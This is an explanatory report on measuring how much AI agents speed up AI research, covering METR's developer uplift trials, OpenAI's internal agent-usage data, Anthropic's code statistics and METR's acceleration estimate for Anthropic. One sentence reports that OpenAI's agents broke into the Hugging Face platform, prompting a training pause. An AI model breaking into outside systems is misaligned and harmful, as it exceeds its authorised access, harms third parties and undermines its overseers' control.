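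METR's grades for evaluation design went up, but the number of useful designs stayed at zero. Similarly, Claude's average in Epoch AI's tests rose from 65% for Fable 5.1 to about 82% for Fable 5.2, but no task met the employee standard. That 17-point rise is only suggestive, because Epoch AI may have changed some tasks or criteria between its two rounds. Fable 5.2 also scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, where work must be acceptable to a client to pass.

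OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both averaged 65%, which complicates this account. If the rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model did not improve at all, while the other company's improved a great deal within weeks. Better scores on verifiable tasks would then not automatically bring better judgment. But the gap doesn't look permanent if one company can narrow it so much in a single release.

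Nobody has a good explanation for why agents are so uneven. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, also on LessWrong, tested whether the features of METR's tasks could explain which ones agents do unusually well or badly. The features behind the most popular theories explained almost nothing. Its author lists several possible reasons, including the crudeness of rating each feature yes or no and errors in the human completion times. METR's suite also contained only tasks that a program can score, so it was poorly suited to testing the effect of verifiability.

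On balance, hidden progress better explains judgment about experiments, such as noticing a broken setup or keeping to an agreed method. There is too little evidence to say whether this also holds for choosing research directions, because the models that might be good at this are only months old, and the projects they would have chosen are mostly unfinished or were never started.

### Data that could decide the question

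Repeated grading of the same tasks would help most, if testers control for changes in graders' standards. Each year, graders could receive a mix of unlabeled answers from new models, old models and experts. If the old answers got lower grades than before, the graders would have become stricter, and the testers could correct for it. The testers would also need to publish the full grades with the number of acceptable answers, since that number can stay at zero for years.

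The grades can be compared with METR's time horizons, which now double about every 3.6 months. If AI judgment is only lagging, the grades should keep rising toward the experts' level as horizons grow. They should level off below the experts if the gap is lasting, even as horizons grow another tenfold or hundredfold. A year or two of such data would probably be enough to tell which is happening. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

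Grades can't show whether experts are right about which ideas are good. To test that, a lab could ask agents and experienced researchers to rank the same list of proposed experiments, record both rankings, and then run a random selection of the experiments. Random selection matters because labs normally run only the ideas they favor and never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Small experiments would give results within days. Learning the value of a research direction would take much longer, but the lab would have a record of who had predicted it.

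## Experiments on people who work with AI

Most tests give an agent a whole task and judge the result. In AI companies, researchers mostly work alongside agents, handing over some steps and checking what comes back. An agent that can't finish a project may still save a researcher days, and one that scores well alone may slow the researcher down if its code needs a lot of checking. Measuring uplift, or how much agents help researchers, therefore requires studying people as they work with agents.

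### Why the comparison has to be random

People who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can give a misleading picture of AI's effect. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists who had taken up coding agents by March 2026 produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automatic grader gave their work higher scores. Anthropic also recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code, its coding agent. Over six months, these 400 started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

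Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still become finished papers. But part of the early adopters' lead probably came from who they were, since productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools.

Random assignment deals with this problem because a coin flip doesn't favor productive people or easy tasks. Every task has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without, and nobody can observe both. If chance decides which tasks get AI, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard on average, and the effect of AI is

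$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A value of −50% means that people need half the time, so they work twice as fast.

Random assignment can't stop the control group from using AI. In Anthropic's trial, 25% of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those who got Claude Code. The 14% is therefore the effect of offering one more AI tool to people who may already have others, and the effect of using it could be larger. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields such as biosecurity and software engineering. The interviewees also struggled with companies that changed a model during a trial, and with participants who differed greatly in how well they used AI.

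### The slowdown of 2025

The best-known trial of this kind found that AI made people slower. For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were public codebases averaging 1.1 million lines.

Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't make AI seem faster by splitting the tasks that allowed it into smaller pieces. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded many of their screens. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7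 Sonnet.

The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although almost everyone had expected them to be faster. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
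| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But because people do a given task only once, a developer who spends two hours on a bug with AI never finds out that it would have taken 100 minutes without it. Experience therefore does little to correct a mistaken belief about whether AI saves time. Some developers also found that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

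Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of this result, including too much faith in AI and the developers' deep knowledge of their own code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. The models also lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years on a project. For these reasons, the result is a poor guide to how AI affects a researcher writing a new script for a small experiment. It applies better to engineers who maintain an AI company's main training program, though only with the tools of early 2025.

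The gap between believed and measured speedups is still a reason for caution, even though those tools are now out of date. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR considers such surveys useful because they are cheap, but flawed because people find complex questions about quantities hard to answer. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would lower the survey's range to between 0.9 and 1.3. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and value differs from speed, but AI companies' surveys of their own staff also rely on workers' estimates and so have the same weakness.

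### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect, but METR believes that both probably understate the benefit.

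The problem was that developers didn't want to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% said they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

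Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, nine of which take two hours with or without AI, while the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial finds no saving. METR (2026) argues that the bias is limited because selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But as the example shows, that holds only if AI would not have saved an extreme amount of time on the missing tasks.

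Other problems arose once the work began. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. If people drop the slowest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who switched to other work while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. This seems right. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that it was plausible AI had slowed the work at first, but "much much harder to believe now". The trial gives reason to distrust such impressions, though the later estimates are consistent with this one.

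Assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part. The alternatives METR considered included shorter and better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same task. METR's *Notes* also describe an attempt to use 5,305 records of its own staff's Claude Code sessions to calculate an upper limit on the time saved.

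### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

METR tried the last option in a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, published on November 30, 2026, as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A script that runs in half the time lets a team try twice as many variations on the same chips. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was several months older.

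This design avoids the worst problems of the previous trial. There is only one task, so participants cannot withhold tasks that suit AI. Everyone gets to use AI, so enthusiasts have no reason to refuse to take part. The speed of a script is easy to measure, whereas the earlier trials relied on developers to report how long they had worked.

Bravansky and Mahamud looked for the moment when participants with Fable 5 had done as well as participants with Opus 4.6 did by the end. If *r*(*t*) is a group's result after *t* hours of active human work, this is the time *t*\* at which

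$$r_{\text{Fable}}(t^*) = r_{\text{Opus}}(8)$$

It came after about 4.4 hours, so the speedup was 8/4.4, or about 1.8.

The 1.8 measures how much faster people reached a given result, and the scripts' running times could differ by much more or much less. Suppose the script took 60 minutes to run at first, and the Opus 4.6 group cut that to 20 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and 18 minutes after eight. A Fable 5 group that reached 18 minutes after 4.4 hours would have a speedup of 1.8, but its script would take only 10% less time to run than the other group's at that point. Optimization often follows this pattern because people find the easy improvements first. The ratio may also change with the time limit, as the comparison between agents and experts did on RE-Bench.

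The pilot has no group without AI, so its 1.8 measures the uplift from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, not over working unaided. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's developers, the figure for Fable 5 would be only 1.5. The comparison is still useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a better model, or to anyone tracking how quickly uplift grows from one model to the next.

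The speedup is also hard to attribute to people and AI working together. METR calls these runs "hybrid" because they combine a person with a model, but agents do well alone on verifiable work such as speeding up a script. If Fable 5 could get nearly as far without a person, the 1.8 figure would mostly reflect the difference between the models.

Researchers can still run trials with a group that works without AI if participants agree to a small set of tasks in advance. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five of the authors each tried to reproduce the results of ten papers in machine learning and social science, working with an agent on five papers and without one on the other five. Those 50 attempts are enough to learn where in the work an agent helps, but probably too few to estimate a speedup precisely. The participants' expectations could also have affected how they worked.

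METR published its pilot as a note, which gets less review than its main research, and its estimate of 1.8 comes from a single script. More participants would make the estimate for that script more precise but couldn't show whether Fable 5 helps as much with designing a new test of long-document reading. To find that out, METR would have to repeat the experiment on many tasks, including some without a numerical score to improve.

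### When everyone lost the better model

Differences between models can be harder to see outside the laboratory. An American export-control directive cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 from June 12 until July 1, 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats the cutoff as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's access to something for reasons unrelated to their work. The best remaining model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test.

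The study tracks developers' merge rate, the share of their proposed code changes that end up in a project. It subtracts the change among developers who had never used Fable 5 from the change among Fable 5 users, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday. As the title states, developers did not get more work done with the higher-scoring model. Besides the suspension, the study covers eight upgrades of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, but developers chose when to switch, so those results can show only associations.

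This result is compatible with METR's pilot. A developer who writes twice as many changes and has the same share accepted is twice as productive, but the merge rate doesn't change. People may also give a better model harder work, which would lower the merge rate. Opus 4.8 was two releases newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the users who lost Fable 5 probably gave up less. But the study is a good reason not to expect a 1.8-fold speedup in everyday programming, where much of the work has no score to improve and other people have to approve it.

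### From one task to a research organization

Experiments with a fixed task don't measure one of the main ways people benefit from AI, which is by choosing different work. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose an agent helps a researcher on the long-document project build an interactive map of the training data in one hour instead of 20. The uplift on that task is twentyfold, but the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on the map, so it is probably worth much less than 20 hours of ordinary work. The pilot measures only speed on a task that METR chose, so it could overstate or understate the gain for people who choose their own tasks.

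Agents also let one person run several tasks at once, but participants in a single-task trial have little chance to do this. In March, METR (2026) described a tabletop exercise in which three people pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours. The agents carried out ideas as soon as anyone had them, so the players spent their time understanding results or checking work. They also had to find enough for the agents to do overnight, when the agents could perhaps do 200 hours of human work.

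The exercise led to a guess that such agents, with horizons 17 times as long as those of February 2026, would make an organization three times as fast. That would make speed proportional to the horizon to the power 0.39. By this rule, a 1.8-fold speedup would take a horizon of 54 hours, about 4.5 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That is longer than the work-week horizon METR found for the best models in November. The horizons are uncertain enough to explain the difference, and the rule comes from a game. Still, a single script would plausibly be easier to speed up than a whole organization.

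One reason is that an organization has a limited number of chips. If a team's share of the cluster has room for 20 small training runs a week and the team already does all 20, writing scripts faster won't produce a 21st. The researchers would have more time to choose and interpret their runs, which could be very valuable, but no trial of coding speed would measure that benefit. METR's task is a partial exception, because a fine-tuning script that runs faster uses less chip time, leaving room for more runs.

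Eight hours is also too short for people to learn much about working with a new model. In 2025, METR saw no clear improvement over people's first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but a team might need months to reorganize its work around agents. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies often fail to distinguish how well people use AI now from how well they would use it after years of practice. Longer trials are difficult because the control group's own use of AI can change during the study. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October.

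A phased rollout, one of the solutions Paskov and colleagues discuss, could capture more of this. An AI company could give a new model to a random half of its teams a month before the rest. Every team would choose its own projects and run as many agents as it liked, and the company would count useful experiments instead of hours. The waiting teams would still benefit from the other teams' code and results, so the measured difference would probably understate the model's effect. The company would also have to withhold its best model from half its researchers for a month.

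## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies can observe their own researchers building the next model with the newest agents, and as many of them as they can use. Outside testers have to imitate these conditions. In 2026 OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use agents, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. These records come closer than any test to showing whether AI is speeding up AI research. But the companies did not randomly assign researchers to work with or without agents, so there is no control group, and each company chooses what to publish.

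### Agent hours and dollars at OpenAI

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's September report. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this ratio to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human workday, including time from subagents (agents started by other agents). That is slightly more than one agent per person running day and night.

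Running time doesn't measure how much agents accomplish. An agent adds one workday to the total whether it spends eight hours repeating a failed command or doing something that would take a person a week. A faster model that did the same tasks in half the time would halve the figure. Still, a figure of 3.1 means that much of the agents' activity must happen unwatched, because nobody can watch 25 hours of it in an eight-hour day.

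Spending grew even faster. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's second report, published in November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", puts the median at $2,400 a day, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users.

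OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, and some of the increase may come from more expensive models instead of more work. The company also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Still, the chips could be used to train models or serve paying customers, so OpenAI would be unlikely to spend so much on agents if its managers thought the work was worthless. But the bill doesn't measure how much the work is worth.

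### How often the agents succeed

To estimate how often agents do what researchers ask, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an agent that examines a session and tries to establish whether the task succeeded. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out of its charts any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a reminder about a file or a correction that saves the whole task, and the two have very different implications for automation.

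According to the November report, agents working unaided in October completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes these as delegated tasks. This matters because researchers choose what to delegate, and they presumably keep some of the work they expect agents to do badly.

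The 46% success rate looks low for models with time horizons of about a work week, but the two results may be consistent. METR times people who are new to the code, and its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, and a success rate near one half would be about right for a 40-hour horizon. Vague requests, which are common in real work and rare in METR's suite, could also explain the difference.

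The classifier can't always tell whether a task succeeded, and OpenAI's September charts exclude the uncertain cases. Let *u* be the share of sessions with an uncertain outcome and *s* the success rate among the others. The success rate over all sessions, *R*, then satisfies

$$s(1-u) \le R \le s(1-u) + u$$

Suppose *s* is 46% and the outcome is uncertain in 30% of sessions. The success rate over all sessions could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. It is more likely to be in the lower part of that range if the uncertain cases are mostly open-ended tasks, because agents do worse on those. A rate that excludes uncertain cases is therefore a better measure of performance on verifiable tasks than on research.

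The classifier may also be wrong when its confidence is high, like the automatic judge that greatly overrated GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. If OpenAI's classifier similarly overrates work that looks finished, some of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from failures that look more like successes. I would be surprised if that explained most of a doubling in seven months, but the question could be settled by having the researchers who assigned the tasks grade a set of sessions.

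### When the mix of tasks changes

Success rates varied widely between types of task. In the November report, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The overall rate can therefore rise without agents improving at any type of task, if they are given more of the tasks they already do well.

| Share of monitoring tasks | Share of serving-code tasks | Average success rate |
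|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% |

Researchers delegate more than the two kinds of work assumed in the table, and the mix at OpenAI changed. The company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. More monitoring would raise the average.

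An increase in difficulty would have the opposite effect. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time. If they gave each better model harder work, the success rate could stay flat even as the agents improved a great deal. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this, since two three-hour tasks can differ widely in difficulty.

OpenAI could separate improvements in its agents from changes in the tasks they are given by saving a few hundred requests from March, with the files as they were at the time, and giving them to each new model. *ARE-bench* uses recorded sessions in roughly this way. A rising score on the saved requests could not come from a change in the mix of tasks, though the requests would gradually become less typical of current work.

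### Experiments, help desks and chips

OpenAI also reported that as agents became more common, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose, reaching a record in August 2026. We would expect this if agents had removed a bottleneck, but OpenAI points out that its supply of compute had also grown considerably since 2025. More compute would allow more experiments even if the agents had done nothing. The count also doesn't distinguish informative experiments from unnecessary ones.

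Several teams at OpenAI had held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel where people answer them. Researchers had no reason to stop asking for help unless they were getting it elsewhere or needed it less. Better infrastructure could have reduced the need, but OpenAI's staff also report that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. I find this decline in requests more persuasive than the 3.1-workday figure, though it concerns only one obstacle in the run phase.

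An interruption at OpenAI in the summer gives some evidence about another obstacle, the supply of chips. The company had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On August 7, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computers because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed.

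So researchers found other uses for most of the free chips within days. They presumably already had experiments waiting, which would mean that a shortage of chips was limiting research more than a shortage of ideas or code.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

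By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. An agent may write 400 lines where an experienced engineer would have reused an existing function and written 40. The extra lines also need maintenance.

The timing of the increases is the most informative part of these figures. Output per engineer had been flat for four years, and the increases came when the models gained new abilities. A general trend toward longer programs probably would not have produced those two changes of pace. The figures therefore support the claim that agents changed how Anthropic builds software. They show little about how much faster the company improves its models, because most of an engineer's code affects model training only indirectly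 or not at all.

### Asking the staff

People who use the agents might know how much the agents help, and Anthropic used an internal survey as evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's risk reports assess the catastrophic risks its AI systems pose. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

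METR reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In its 2025 trial, developers felt they were working faster when they were working more slowly.

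Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, an error that could matter a lot in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and records no one as saying yes. As many as 14% of all staff could still think so, since at that share a sample of 20 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. If one of the 20 never answered, that person might have been the only one to say yes, and counting them as a no would hide this.

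METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI could substantially speed up research well before it replaced the researchers, and this could also lead to dangerous capabilities sooner than expected. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

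Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which the report only summarized. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but an ordinary reader could not have checked the argument.

Staff opinions have since become much more enthusiastic. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions, and the average answer was that the best internal model made people about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can see one another's reactions in such a poll, and enthusiasts are probably more likely to vote.

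The twelvefold speedup figure covers only people's own work, not the time training runs take, so even if it is accurate, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second investigation, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training compute, the number of employees, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They also had access to Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented.

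Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose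 that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible, since a rival would benefit from knowing which research methods had worked. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because the redactions prevent anyone from finding a mistake. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A second outside group with access to the same evidence could have checked METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

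METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also recognized that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. None of this is a good reason to dismiss the findings, but evaluators who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to criticize it strongly.

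### Two years of progress in one

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. A model can keep gaining points on such an index after it has mastered the easier tests. METR compared two growth rates:

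$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per month since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

A value of 2 would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The published estimates vary considerably with the method.

| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
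| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, which also draws on redacted evidence | About 2 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and statistical assumptions, which matters more. Such an index has no natural unit like an hour or a dollar, so analysts have to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than they assume, recent models have improved by more than the index shows. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about this distribution produce accelerations ranging from 1.1, which would be hardly noticeable, to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

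METR dates each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the public models alone fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the newer internal models makes a lasting change in the rate more likely. It also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

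METR offers two explanations for why including other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case their scores might be the better guide to real ability. If Anthropic's earlier rate, which serves as the baseline, had been 36% higher than measured, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to 1.4.

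Benchmark scores could also exaggerate progress over time if a company started training more heavily on tasks resembling the tests, because its scores would rise more than its models' general ability. METR found no acceleration in training compute that could explain the result, but the public can't examine how Anthropic's choice of training tasks changed. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. When the best models miss only a few questions, a small change in scores can produce a large change in the index, so the estimates for the newest models are the least certain.

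Even a perfect index of general ability might measure research ability poorly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic described in August and did not plan to release. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the wide range of skills that a public model needs. If companies build more models for research, general indexes may increasingly miss the abilities that matter most for acceleration.

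### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration in progress, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the faster growth began.

The 80% applies to the increase in the rate, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and the effects of the causes add together, AI contributed 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.18 times the old rate. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI's contribution would be 0.32.

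One researcher told METR that AI might speed up research by making more experiments practical. People used to skip certain experiments because implementing each idea took a day or two, and they now try far more of them. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much came from AI. New employees also bring ideas from elsewhere, which a count of employees would miss.

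Another possible cause is a new way of training models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures, and it attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A one-time improvement like this can speed up progress for a year or more even if people do all the research. This explains Anthropic's recent growth less well, because reasoning models first appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes their early gains. But developers have kept extending the method, so it may still account for some of the difference.

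Compute is the hardest rival explanation to deal with, because companies use it both to train their main models and to run experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments, since extra ideas are useless if nobody can test them. Accounting for this reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI to less than half.

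The strength of this argument depends on how much compute Anthropic added, not how much it had reason to add. There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between AI and compute. Suppose agents let a team prepare twice as many experiments, and the company then buys enough chips to run them. The resulting acceleration depends on both the extra experiments and the chips. One can reasonably say that AI set it off, but a government that wanted to slow it down might do so by restricting compute for experiments, the policy that Tadepalli's analysis supports.

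Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". METR did not find that AI was running the research, so its estimate mostly reflects how much AI speeds up the people doing it. The estimate suggests that people working with agents can accelerate progress substantially before AI can take over the decide phase.

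### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

These estimates have a practical use in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's precautions to what its models can do. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions:

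1. Anthropic observes or expects that its overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but less confidently than before because its best task-based tests had become saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The speed of progress therefore became more important evidence. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

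The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low. But the private version also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". I think METR is right, because nobody can measure this quantity well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording suggested a safety margin that the private figures did not support.

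METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks the company has already met it. Both views are consistent with the published numbers. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and its interval extends well above 2, while the estimate that includes all developers is clearly below 2. METR also compared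 recent progress with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. That rate could be higher than the average, especially if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of those months, which would make the threshold harder to meet.

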